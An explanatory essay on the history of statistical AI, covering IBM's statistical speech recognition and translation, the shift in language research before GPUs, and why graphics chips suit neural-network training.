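# How graphics chips and internet-scale data contributed to the revival of statistical AI

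## What does the account claim, and what must one know to judge it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do tasks people do by thinking, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. The field dates from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. *What is deep learning?*, a chapter of the textbook Deep Learning with Python, recounts that until the late 1980s most researchers tried to reach this goal by writing human knowledge down as explicit rules. The makers of the leading systems of the 2020s instead write few rules and let a computer adjust the system using enormous numbers of examples.

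People commonly attribute the revival of statistical AI to two things that came from outside the field, the mass of training data on the web and the computing power of graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs are chips with many simple cores that apply the same operation to much data at once, and manufacturers had developed them for three-dimensional games. Neural networks, the family of programs behind today's AI, could not reliably beat rival methods until these "two developments from outside of AI" came along, the historian Hansen Hsu wrote in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025). People usually date the change to 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto used GPUs to train a network called AlexNet on ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs, and won that year's ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the ImageNet project,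 later said that "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time" at that moment. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes the interview, in which she named the three elements as neural networks, big data and GPU computing.

Magazines and textbooks repeat the story with small differences. Berkeley Science Review's *How the brain graphics and the internet sparked the AI revolution* (2020) gives Li's three elements, with the Internet in place of big data. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists labelled data, GPUs and "algorithmic advances", and suggests free, high-quality software as a possible fourth cause. These differences matter because, if better algorithms also contributed, chips and data explain less of the revival.

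### One task done two ways

Symbolic AI programs reason with rules and facts written down by people, while statistical programs get their behaviour from examples. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham describes the results of trying both on his own junk mail.

He spent about six months writing rules to filter spam. The early ones worked well. A filter that looked for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his genuine mail. Catching the last few percent of spam was hard because each stricter rule threw away more genuine messages, and he had to read thousands of spams to think of new rules.

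Then he tried counting. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 genuine ones and had a program count how often each word occurred in each pile. If a word occurs b times in B spam messages and g times in G genuine ones, its spam probability is

p = (b/B) / (2g/G + b/B).

The 2 is there to favour genuine mail. Suppose a word appears 200 times in the spam and 5 times in the rest. Its score is 0.05 / (0.0025 + 0.05), or about 0.95. When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose scores are furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them. It multiplies the scores together, then subtracts each score from one and multiplies the results together, and divides the first product by the sum of both products. In Graham's mail "sex" scored 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, so a message with both, and no other evidence, gets 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%. Anything above 90% counts as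 spam.

The program found clues that Graham had never thought of. One was "ff0000", the code for bright red in web pages, which was as strong a sign of spam as any pornographic term. He still made choices, such as what to treat as a word and how far to favour genuine mail, but he no longer had to know what spam looks like.

### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a more elaborate statistical method, made of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple curve, such as y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), to produce its output. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the bottom layer takes in the brightness of each pixel and the top layer gives ten numbers, one for each possible digit. The weights, also called parameters, determine how the network turns the pixel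 values into those ten numbers.

The network's weights start out random, so its first answers are useless. For each training example, an algorithm measures the gap between the network's output and the right answer, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap. Training usually goes through the whole collection of examples many times.

A training example specifies only what the top layer should have produced, so it is hard to know which way to adjust a weight in a middle layer. Backpropagation solves this problem. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made it popular in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, though others had found it independently. After a forward pass has computed every unit's output, a backward pass starts at the top, where the effect of each output on the error is the output minus the desired value. From this, the chain rule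 gives the effect of the unit's total input, and from that the effects of each weight feeding it and each unit in the layer below, where the same steps repeat. One forward and one backward pass give the right direction for every weight in the network. Each weight then moves by a small constant times its effect on the error, with the sign reversed. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that the simplest version of this method suits "local computations in parallel hardware", two decades before GPUs became easy to program for it.

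Backpropagation lets a network's middle layers learn useful features, the measurements on which the network bases its decision. In earlier networks with a single adjustable layer, people fixed these measurements by hand.

### Why size costs examples and arithmetic

Even a tiny network needs a lot of training. Rumelhart and colleagues trained one with two middle units to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical. Training took 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible rows, or 91,200 presentations.

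For larger networks the bill is easy to estimate. The textbook section *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, from Dive into Deep Learning, counts the multiply-and-add steps in one forward pass, takes the backward pass to cost twice as much again, and counts each step as two floating-point operations (FLOP). The total for training is

steps per example × 3 × 2 × number of examples × number of sweeps.

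AlexNet has about 60 million weights and needs about a billion arithmetic steps per image. Training it with 90 passes through 1.2 million images took roughly 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP. LeNet, a digit-reading network from the 1990s, has 61,706 weights and needs 416,520 steps per image. Both are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, so their arithmetic grows with the size of the image as well as the number of weights.

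Larger networks also tend to need more examples, because a network with enough weights can in effect memorise a small collection and then do badly on new examples. This is called overfitting. Dive into Deep Learning describes a model with 60 million weights applied to a benchmark of some 10,000 images. Extra examples make memorising harder, but they also increase the amount of arithmetic, since the number of examples is a factor in the formula.

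The link between weights and examples is looser than it sounds, though. Another of the 1986 networks learned facts about two family trees. From the layout that Rumelhart and colleagues describe, it had 576 connections, yet they trained it on only 100 facts. It still got all four facts left out of training right. Four test cases are very few, but the result does not fit a simple rule that weights must not outnumber examples. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) argues that researchers misapplied statistical theory, concluded that large networks were bound to overfit, and so kept to small ones. If that is right, a mistaken belief held neural networks back alongside any shortage of chips or data.

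### Two changes, often told as one

Graham's filter and AlexNet both learn from examples, and neither is symbolic AI. But Graham chose words as the features his filter would use, while AlexNet learned its own features from raw pixels. Because of this difference, they belong to two separate events.

The statistical turn was the move from symbolic to statistical methods, which in speech and language took place mainly during the 1980s and 1990s. The deep learning turn, from about 2009 to 2015, was a move within statistical AI from methods that relied on hand-designed features (measurements chosen by people) to large neural networks that learn their own. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dates the rise of machine learning to the late 1980s and 1990s and identifies a remaining bottleneck, the need for people to create the right features from the raw data. According to the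 Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI* (2024), Li also described two steps, a quiet revolution of statistical modelling that was under way by the 1990s and a rebirth of the field from around 2010 or 2012.

Popular versions often treat the shift from rules to learning from data and the later turn to deep learning as one event. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) mentions earlier work on machine learning, but then says AI switched "all of a sudden" from symbolic reasoning to big data. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the GPUs, wrote in *Accelerating AI with GPUs* that AlexNet "had beaten the best human-coded software". This is half right, because people had coded the features by hand, but support vector machines had won the 2010 and 2011 contests, and these are statistical programs that learn from examples where to draw the line between categories. AlexNet's victory was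 therefore part of the turn to deep learning, and it cannot show that learning from data had just overtaken rules.

### Four claims to test

The popular account contains at least four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The simplest claim, about timing, is that the change came when the chips and the data did. This can be checked against dates, and the answer may differ between the two turns. Nvidia released CUDA, its system for writing general programs for GPUs, in 2007, and ImageNet appeared in 2009, so neither can have caused anything that happened in the 1990s. The dates do fit the deep learning turn, but they also fit other explanations. Dive into Deep Learning lists "three catalysts that converged in 2012", one of which is a set of new training techniques.

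A stronger claim is that the revival required GPUs and internet-scale data. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) says deep networks could show their potential "only once sufficient data and computational power became available". Understanding AI supports the idea with a thought experiment about Yann LeCun, who built the digit-reading networks. In the early 1990s he could not have trained anything the size of AlexNet, because no chip was fast enough, and even with a supercomputer he would have lacked the pictures. Nobody can rerun history to check this, so the usable evidence comes from networks that succeeded without GPUs or without a huge dataset, and from old designs that researchers later trained on modern machines. The claim also depends on what exactly was necessary. The lecture *Why is deep learning taking off?* credits the ability to train very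 large networks "either on a CPU or a GPU", a CPU being an ordinary general-purpose processor. On that view, the revival needed enough computing power, and the GPU was one way to get it.

Hsu claims that deep networks, big datasets and GPU computing were complementary, writing that "Each of these needed the other." Two inputs are complements if each helps more when the other is also increased. The natural test is an experiment with four arms: little data and little computing, more data only, more computing only, and more of both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system starts with 30% errors. More data alone lowers this to 28%, more computing alone to 29%, and both together to 18%. The separate gains add up to 3 points and the joint gain is 12, so data and computing are complements. An experiment that varied only one of them would make it look nearly useless.

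The same figures undermine the last claim, which is about how much of the gain each ingredient explains. Data gets credit for 2 of the 12 points if it is added first and 11 if it is added second. The more strongly the ingredients complement each other, the less sense it makes to ask for a single percentage. Writers still single out one ingredient. Princeton Engineering's *In the hallways of Princeton* calls data "the missing ingredient", while *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)*, from an earlier edition of Dive into Deep Learning, has a section headed "Missing Ingredient: Hardware".

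Research may also deserve some of the credit. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* calls the explanation from cheap computing "reductive" because it leaves research out. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, accepts that hardware and data mattered but argues that they would have achieved little without the conceptual step of recognizing that language, image generation and game-playing could all become problems of predicting a target and correcting the error. Researchers can measure part of research's contribution by holding data and computing fixed, replacing an old method with a new one, and recording the gain, which is known as algorithmic progress. The step Rothschild describes is harder to measure that way because it concerns which problems people thought to give to a neural network.

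## Had statistical methods already displaced symbolic ones before GPUs were used?

Statistical methods had displaced symbolic ones in speech recognition and language processing most of a decade before GPUs were used. The change began in a speech recognition group at IBM and spread to translation, then to most research on language.

### Speech recognition at IBM

IBM started its speech group in 1972 because managers feared that computers would soon be so powerful that nobody would need better ones, and speech recognition looked likely to use a lot of computing. Frederick Jelinek, who ran the group, tells the story in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), the text of a talk on automatic speech recognition (ASR) and machine translation (MT).

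Jelinek came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, and his group treated speech as a message sent over such a channel. A speaker has a string of words W in mind, and the machine receives a sound A. The recogniser looks for the W that maximises P(A|W) · P(W). The acoustic model estimates P(A|W), the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and the language model estimates P(W), the probability that anyone would say those words.

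In the 1970s ARPA, the US defence department's research agency, paid several universities and companies to build speech systems. Most of these systems used stored templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek thought the best was Dragon, by the graduate students Jim and Janet Baker. It used hidden Markov models, which treat a word as a chain of unseen states, each producing sounds with certain probabilities. Jelinek was not a neutral judge, because IBM, where he worked, used the same models and later hired the Bakers.

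For the language model the group first hoped for a grammar. A linguist at IBM promised to "just make a little grammar" and never did, so they counted words instead. To estimate the probability of a word given the two before it, they took a body of text, counted how often the three words occurred in a row, and divided by the count for the first two. Most possible triples never turn up in any given text, though, and a probability of zero would make the recogniser fail whenever a speaker used one. They therefore blended three estimates:

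P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ · f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ · f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ · f(w₃).

Here f is the share obtained by counting, and the three weights λ add up to 1. A triple missing from the text still gets some probability from its last two words, or from its last word alone. Models that predict a word from the few words before it are called n-gram models.

By 1984 the group's Tangora system could transcribe sentences read aloud with a 5,000-word vocabulary in close to real time, as long as the speaker had trained the system on their voice and paused between words. It ran on IBM array processors. Like GPUs, these machines apply the same arithmetic to long lists of numbers, but they had nothing to do with graphics.

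### Translation with the same formula

In 1987 the group turned to translation and kept the formula, changing only the letters. To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e with the highest probability given f, where

P(e|f) ∝ P(f|e) · P(e).

This is Bayes' theorem without its denominator, P(f), which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every candidate e. Brown and colleagues, in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), call the resulting rule the "Fundamental Equation" of machine translation. It rests on the deliberate fiction that the French speaker first thought of an English sentence and then translated it mentally. The language model, P(e), gives the probability of the English sentence, and the translation model, P(f|e), gives the probability that a translator would turn it into the French one.

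The table below compares three candidate translations of the French phrase "le chien". The 0.61 probability that "the" becomes "le" is the IBM group's estimate from its data. The other figures are invented, and the example leaves out the effect of word order on P(f|e).

| Candidate e | P(e) | P(f\|e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dog | 0.0001 | 0.61 × 0.8 = 0.488 | 0.0000488 |
| the man | 0.0005 | 0.61 × 0.0001 = 0.000061 | 0.00000003 |
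| dog the | 0.00000001 | 0.61 × 0.8 = 0.488 | 0.000000005 |

"The man" is the most likely English phrase but a poor match for the French. "Dog the" has the right words in an order no one would use. Only "the dog" is both likely English and a good match for the French, and it scores more than a thousand times higher than the others.

The hard part is estimating the translation probabilities without a dictionary. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, known as Hansards, which by law must be kept in both English and French. A program extracted some three million pairs of sentences from about 100 million words of English and the matching French. The pairs don't show which words correspond, so the program began by assuming that every French word was an equally likely translation of every English word.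 It used those guesses to calculate how probable each way of matching the words was, re-estimated the translation probabilities from the more probable matchings, and repeated the process. The probability of "le" as a translation of "the" rises with each round because "le" keeps appearing opposite sentences that contain "the".

The program calculated that the most probable French translation of "hear" was "bravo", with a probability of 0.992, because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!". It also estimated how many French words each English word tends to produce. For "hear" the number was either one or none, with roughly equal probability, which allowed the two words of "Hear, hear!" to be translated as a single "bravo".

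In the main test, the program translated 73 new French sentences using a vocabulary of 1,000 English words. Brown and colleagues judged 48% of the translations reasonable. That figure is generous because it includes legitimate translations of the French that differed in meaning from the official version. Only 22 of the 73, or 30%, kept the official meaning. Correcting the program's output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type the translations from scratch. The program had learned from only about 1% of the available sentence pairs.

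Many experts thought the statistical approach misguided. In his lecture *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, Ney (2012) recalls that most specialists in language processing and AI accepted the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1969 verdict that the "probability of a sentence" was a useless notion. When the IBM group sent its first translation results to the COLING conference in 1988, Jelinek reports, an anonymous reviewer wrote, "The crude force of computers is not science." The paper appeared in the proceedings anyway. In it, Brown et al. (1988) conceded that only a machine that translated well could refute the "many weighty objections" to their ideas.

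### Measuring the change

In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (2008), Hall, Jurafsky and Manning tried to date the change from some 12,500 papers in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose annual meeting is the main conference in the study of language by computer. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers, to estimate how much of each paper belonged to each group. One group, which they labelled probabilistic models, contained "model", "probability", "corpus" and "statistical". They averaged over all the papers in a year to get the group's share for that year.

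Probabilistic models started to become more common around 1988. Work on meaning and understanding fell steeply from 1978 to 2001, and translation research moved from older methods to statistical ones. Hall and colleagues also looked at the ten papers from 1988 that best fitted the new topics. Six of them dealt with speech or had authors who had already published on it, which suggests that speech researchers brought the methods over from their own field.

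The exact year is uncertain because eight of those ten papers came from two conferences that did not meet every year, so the start may look sharper than it was. A topic model also measures vocabulary, so it cannot distinguish a paper that uses probabilities from one that argues against them. But a plot drawn from two independent surveys of ACL meetings shows a similar shift. Kenneth Church, who took part in the change, reproduces the plot in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) and calls the shift "striking (and no longer controversial)". *Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021), which he co-wrote, reports that the ACL's conferences had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones a decade later.

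*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) compared how much symbolic and neural network publications across AI as a whole were cited between 1935 and 2005. Searching Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for terms such as "expert system" and "theorem prover" returned 65,522 symbolic publications. Searching for terms such as "perceptron" (an early neural network) and "artificial neural network" returned 106,278. The symbolic group was cited more from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and the neural network group was clearly ahead from the mid-1990s.

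This comparison is good evidence that symbolic AI lost ground in the early 1990s, but poor evidence of what replaced it. Neither group includes hidden Markov models, n-grams or support vector machines, so the comparison omits the methods that took over language research. The ratio would rise even if neural network research merely shrank more slowly than symbolic research. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with interviews in the same article, in which researchers remember the years after 1995 as the worst ever for neural networks.

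The second figure in Cardon and colleagues maps the 100 most cited authors in 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence, linking those cited together. An algorithm split the map into two camps. One camp included Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who are known for neural networks, but also Leo Breiman, who invented decision trees, and Vladimir Vapnik, who developed support vector machines. So the main division in the citations was between symbolic AI and learning from examples in general.

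Nvidia released the first GPU in 1999, according to Understanding AI, and CUDA came several years later. By then almost no one at the ACL's conferences was still publishing non-statistical work, so GPUs cannot have caused the shift to statistical methods.

### What did cause it

Warren Weaver, an American mathematician, had suggested translating by statistics in 1949, but researchers soon dropped the idea on theoretical grounds. Brown and colleagues believed that the real obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. By 1990 computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950, and large collections of text were easy to get. As in the popular account of deep learning, more computing and more data made an old idea work. But the computing came from general-purpose machines and the occasional array processor, and the data came mostly from institutions that had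 put their text on computers for their own purposes.

The collections grew quickly. Church quotes a 1993 article he wrote with Robert Mercer of IBM, when the web was still new. Ten years earlier, they wrote, researchers had thought a collection of one million words large, but by then many places had hundreds of millions or even billions.

Researchers also paid people to annotate text. In 1987 IBM commissioned a treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked, from the University of Lancaster. Jelinek cared more about quantity than quality, and he preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists, on the theory that their mistakes would cancel out. The annotators were local housewives, and their leader had dropped out of high school. That same year Jelinek visited DARPA (formerly ARPA) to ask for a large American collection of text. He thought IBM could not hold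 it because owners of text would charge a rich company too much. His request led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which he wanted a university to host. Later work on parsing, the task of finding a sentence's grammatical structure, relied heavily on the Penn Treebank, in which annotators had marked up articles from the Wall Street Journal.

Besides paying for text, the government, through DARPA, supported competitions between 1989 and 1994 in which every team worked on the same task. To attend the Message Understanding Conferences, participants had to enter a test of filling in templates about events described in text. In another series, systems answered spoken questions about flights and fares. *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) traced the careers of about 11,000 authors and concluded that these competitions were a bridge to probabilistic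 methods. Some authors moved from the message-understanding tests into research on evaluation measures and experimental method, and the field then moved on to statistical parsing and language models.

Of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the archive in 1989, 25 were speech researchers. Sixteen of them left when the competitions ended and only nine stayed, mostly by moving into language research. The influx also partly reflects what the archive contains. Hall and colleagues noticed that the surge in speech papers exactly matches the years in which DARPA held a workshop on speech and language. Since probabilistic papers were already appearing in 1988, the competitions probably spread the shift to statistical methods but did not start it.

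Symbolic AI was meanwhile struggling too. Its main commercial product in the 1980s was the expert system, a program that applies "if this, then that" rules, which engineers compiled by interviewing specialists at length. MYCIN, an early one, had 600 rules for diagnosing blood infections. Companies sold many such systems together with expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI, just as ordinary personal computers were getting cheap and powerful. The market collapsed in the late 1980s. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, found that it had turned out an order of magnitude smaller than the predicted $4 billion. He also followed up by telephone on a group of systems listed in a 1987 catalogue and found that most had fallen into disuse by 1992, though about a third were still thriving.

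*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published reports of 440 expert systems in use, some of which cut tasks from days to minutes. Symbolic programs kept working in narrow fields where experts could state the rules.

Church thinks these disappointments helped statistical methods in language research a good deal, because the collapse coincided with a funding shortage from 1987 to 1993 and made people receptive to methods with dependable results. By his account, the field had been "banging its head" on problems such as full understanding, and his generation proposed doing something simple with all the new text. An n-gram model cannot connect a verb to a subject ten words earlier, as Chomsky had pointed out, but most useful connections between words are short. Attempts to handle the rare long ones tended to break more cases than they fixed. Some researchers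 who had favored symbolic methods changed their minds. Brown University's *Charniak gets lifetime award* (2011) reports that Eugene Charniak, a computational linguist there, said on receiving the award that he and many others had taken a "false track" in believing that the mathematics behind their subject was logic.

### What the web added

Web text arrived after statistical methods had largely won, and it made them much stronger. Statistical translation combines a translation model, which needs pairs of sentences in two languages, with a language model, which needs only sentences in the output language and so can use almost unlimited text. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Franz Och of Google showed translation quality rising as he enlarged the language model's training text to more than a trillion words. Listeners left wondering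 whether years of their own research had become irrelevant. By 2007 Google had a language model trained on 2 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), about as much text as some recent neural models have used. It was still an n-gram model, and the system in Och's talk had needed more than a thousand processor cores but no neural network.

Jelinek's group had built language models with decision trees that beat simple counting, but by 2009 he thought the Internet supplied so much text that the gain was not worth the added complexity. Sentences paired with their translations were harder to find. According to Saphra and colleagues, the first version of Google's new system handled only Arabic and English, and researchers had to assemble collections for other languages from sources such as the Bible and the proceedings of the parliament of Nunavut in northern Canada.

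### The field from 2008 to 2011

Just before the shift to deep learning, learning from data was already the standard approach. In 2009, Jelinek called the statistical approach "clearly dominant" in speech and translation. But people still supplied much of the knowledge by choosing the features and labelling the examples. In a typical language project, linguists marked the right answers in a text, such as which words were names of people, and researchers then trained a classifier such as a support vector machine to reproduce the marks. In image recognition, support vector machines using hand-designed features led the field, as the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011 showed.

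Support vector machines were attractive partly because training one is a convex problem. The error is shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill from anywhere leads to the lowest point. A neural network's error has many dips, and training may settle in a poor one. Support vector machines also did very well on small datasets, which were what most people had.

Neural networks had little support by comparison. Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded* dates their decline to 1988, when the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince attacked them as an account of how children learn language. Probabilistic models began to rise in the ACL's papers that same year. Cardon and colleagues put the bad years later, from 1995 to 2007, when conferences rejected papers on neural networks and only a small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on them, with support from a Canadian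 research institute. After the NIPS machine learning conference rejected the group's papers in 2007, they held their own meeting at a nearby hotel, where LeCun gave a talk entitled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

A student who took an AI course at Princeton in 2008, and later wrote about it in Understanding AI, came away thinking that neural networks were a "backwater". Li has said that most of her colleagues saw them as "a dusty artifact". Neural networks did have one solid commercial success, as LeCun's at one time read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States. But attempts to extend them to larger and more complex images had gone badly.

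Even people who thought hard about the field's direction did not foresee the turn to neural networks. Church argued in 2011 that the field swings between data and rules every couple of decades, and suggested that the 2010s might bring a return to rules. He admitted that he had drawn the swings "to make a point" and had not fitted them to data. A decade later, in *Future of Computational Linguistics*, he acknowledged that the change had come from neural networks instead. Deep learning took longer to reach language than images. Nautilus' *Last Words Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, an essay written some years after AlexNet, noted that deep learning had still not dramatically reduced error on higher-level language tasks.

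Prejudice may not fully explain the neglect of neural networks. Cardon and colleagues interviewed three French researchers who had taken part in the revival and who recalled many snubs. One said that when LeCun visited their laboratory, nobody wanted to have lunch with him. But the same researcher also gave a practical reason for the coolness, which was that LeCun's ten-layer network did no better than the one before it. As the researcher remembers it, LeCun replied that there was not enough data.

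## Why do chips built for three-dimensional graphics suit neural networks?

Training a larger network on more examples takes more arithmetic. By the mid-2000s, graphics chips were probably the most powerful computing hardware for the money, according to *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2007). Neural networks can use that power because training one, like drawing a three-dimensional scene, involves repeating a small calculation millions of times on different numbers, and these calculations can mostly be done in any order.

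### How a graphics chip draws

A game describes its world as triangles. To draw a frame, the chip sends them through a sequence of stages called the graphics pipeline.

A graphics chip starts with the vertices, or corners, of the triangles that make up each object, and finds where each one falls on the screen from the player's viewpoint. It writes the vertex's position as four numbers (three coordinates and a 1) and multiplies them by a 4 × 4 matrix, a table of numbers, which takes 16 multiplications. All the vertices of an object share the same matrix. Next, a unit called the rasteriser works out which pixels each triangle covers. The chip then calculates a colour for each covered pixel, typically by looking up a point in a texture (a stored picture of a surface such as brick or grass) and adjusting it for the light. Finally, it discards whatever lies behind something nearer and writes the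 rest to the image.

A screen of 1,600 by 1,200 has 1.92 million pixels, so at 60 frames a second the chip must colour at least 115 million pixels every second. Two things make this easier, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) explain in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*. The chip can process each pixel independently, so it can colour as many at once as it has circuits for. It can also delay any pixel, because the player sees only finished frames. At 60 frames a second, a chip running at 1.3 GHz has over 20 million clock ticks for each frame, so it can delay a pixel by a thousand ticks without the player noticing.

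### Two ways to spend transistors

Nvidia's *GPU Gems 2* (2005), a handbook for graphics programmers, divides a chip's transistors into those that direct the work, those that store data and those that do arithmetic. CPU designers devote many transistors to the first two groups. Many steps in an ordinary program need the result of the step before, so one slow fetch from main memory can delay everything after it. CPUs therefore have large caches, which keep copies of recently used data on the chip, and circuits that predict which way a program will branch and run instructions out of order to reduce waiting. This leaves only a modest part of the chip for arithmetic.

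While a GPU waits for data from memory, it works on other pixels, so it can manage with small caches. It runs the same program for every pixel in a triangle, so one control unit can direct many arithmetic units. *NVIDIA Tesla* (Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, 2008) describes how this worked in the chips that Nvidia introduced in 2006. A thread is one run of the program, for one pixel or one number in a result. The chip groups threads in batches of 32, called warps, and sends each instruction to a whole warp. When one warp is waiting for memory, the core runs another.

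Lee and colleagues, who worked for the CPU maker Intel, compared two chips of the late 2000s:

| | Intel Core i7-960 (CPU) | Nvidia GTX 280 (GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 4 | 30 |
| Numbers a core handles per instruction step | 4 | 8 |
| Clock speed | 3.2 GHz | 1.3 GHz |
| Transistors | 0.7 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Fast memory on the chip | 8 MB cache shared by all cores, plus smaller caches | 16 KB shared memory per core, plus small read-only caches |
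| Data from main or card memory, per second | 32 GB | 141 GB |
| Peak operations per second | 102 billion | 311 to 933 billion, depending on the mix |

Nvidia counts 240 cores in the GTX 280 because it treats each arithmetic unit as a core. The GPU had twice the transistors and at least three times the peak arithmetic rate, but each core ran at less than half the speed. It also took in data more than four times as fast.

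Trends in memory favoured this design. *GPU Gems 2* estimated that a chip's computing capability grew by 71% a year and the data memory could deliver per second by 25%, while the delay before the first number arrived improved by only 5%. Over ten years, those rates multiply capability by more than 200 and data delivery by about 9, but cut the delay by only about 40%. So the programs that gain most do a lot of arithmetic on each number they fetch, a property programmers call high arithmetic intensity.

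### The same form in a neural network

Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which is the size of one of AlexNet's layers. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so one image takes 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, multiplications. Training programs usually process images in batches, and a batch of 128 takes about 2.1 billion. In matrix form,

Y = W · X,

where W holds the weights, with a row for each output, and X holds the inputs, with a column for each image. Moving an object's vertices has the same form. There W is the 4 × 4 matrix and X has a column for each vertex. The network's matrix simply has about a million times as many entries.

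The chip can do the 2.1 billion multiplications in any order because none depends on the result of another. The additions are more constrained because each output is the sum of 4,096 products, but a chip can add the products in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 12 rounds. It can also avoid the problem by having each arithmetic unit add up a different output from start to finish, since none of the batch's 524,288 outputs depends on another. The chip then applies the layer's curve to each sum, running the same short calculation once for every number, much as it does when colouring pixels.

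The backward pass uses two more matrix products. One carries the errors back through the weights to the layer below, and the other combines the errors with the inputs to give the change in each weight. Each requires another 2.1 billion multiplications, so the backward pass counts as twice the forward pass in the formula for training compute. In total, this layer requires about 6.4 billion multiplications per batch.

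Batches also raise the arithmetic intensity. With a single image, the chip fetches 16.8 million weights and uses each of them once, so memory speed limits the calculation. With 128 images, it uses each weight 128 times and performs an average of about 120 multiplications for each number it reads or writes.

Some steps in training must happen in order on any chip, because each layer depends on the output of the one below and each batch depends on the weights left by the previous batch. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) saw this as a reason to prefer a GPU to a group of ordinary processors. If several CPU cores work through different examples and merge their results at the end, the updates no longer happen step by step. A GPU can keep the updates in sequence and divide the arithmetic within each one among thousands of threads.

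Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, which can also be done by multiplying matrices. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, "unrolled" the convolution. In outline, the program copies each patch of the image into a column of one matrix, puts the filters in the rows of another, and multiplies the two. Any fast routine for multiplying matrices then works for these networks too.

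### What fits badly

Programs with many branches waste a GPU's arithmetic units. If 20 threads in a warp take one side of an "if" and 12 take the other, the core runs both sides in turn, with part of the warp idle each time. Programs that jump around memory also suit GPUs poorly. Owens and colleagues give the example of word processing, which mostly follows chains of references from one place in memory to another and does little arithmetic.

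Some heavily numerical work runs faster on a CPU. Lee and colleagues found that the GTX 280, a GPU, sorted numbers more slowly than the Core i7, a CPU. Their method sorts by a few bits at a time and needs fast memory for its working data. The CPU's cache had room to handle eight bits per pass, so sorting 32-bit numbers took four passes. The GPU's 16 KB of fast memory had room for only four bits per pass, so the same job took eight passes.

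In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) rejected support vector machines, hidden Markov models and decision trees because they read memory too often for the graphics cards of the day. They wrote that neural networks seemed "particularly well suited", provided the weights stayed on the card. Raina and colleagues, however, cite a 2008 paper that trained support vector machines on GPUs.

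A neural network can also be too small to benefit from a GPU. A small matrix gives the GPU too few threads to keep it busy while it waits for memory, and the matrix may fit entirely in a CPU's cache. Raina and colleagues found that the GPU's advantage shrank when a network consisted of many small matrices instead of a few large ones.

Moving data to and from the graphics card was often the biggest obstacle. Raina and colleagues timed the multiplication of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices at about 20 milliseconds, and reported that the arithmetic took only 0.5% of that. This figure looks too low, because the product needs about two billion operations, which would take their card, a GTX 280, at least 2 milliseconds at peak speed, or a tenth of the total. Either way, copying data took most of the time. When they grouped 25 multiplications and moved all the data at once, the share of time spent on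 arithmetic rose to as much as 25%.

Training a network can avoid most of the copying to the card because the weights, which make up most of the data, can stay in the card's memory throughout. Only new examples need to be sent. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues trained a network this way, sending images of handwritten digits to the card in groups of 1,000. The network had two layers of weights, and the card did about three multiply-and-add steps per middle unit for each number sent. The network needed at least 300 middle units before the connection stopped limiting the card's speed.

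### From fixed circuits to general programs

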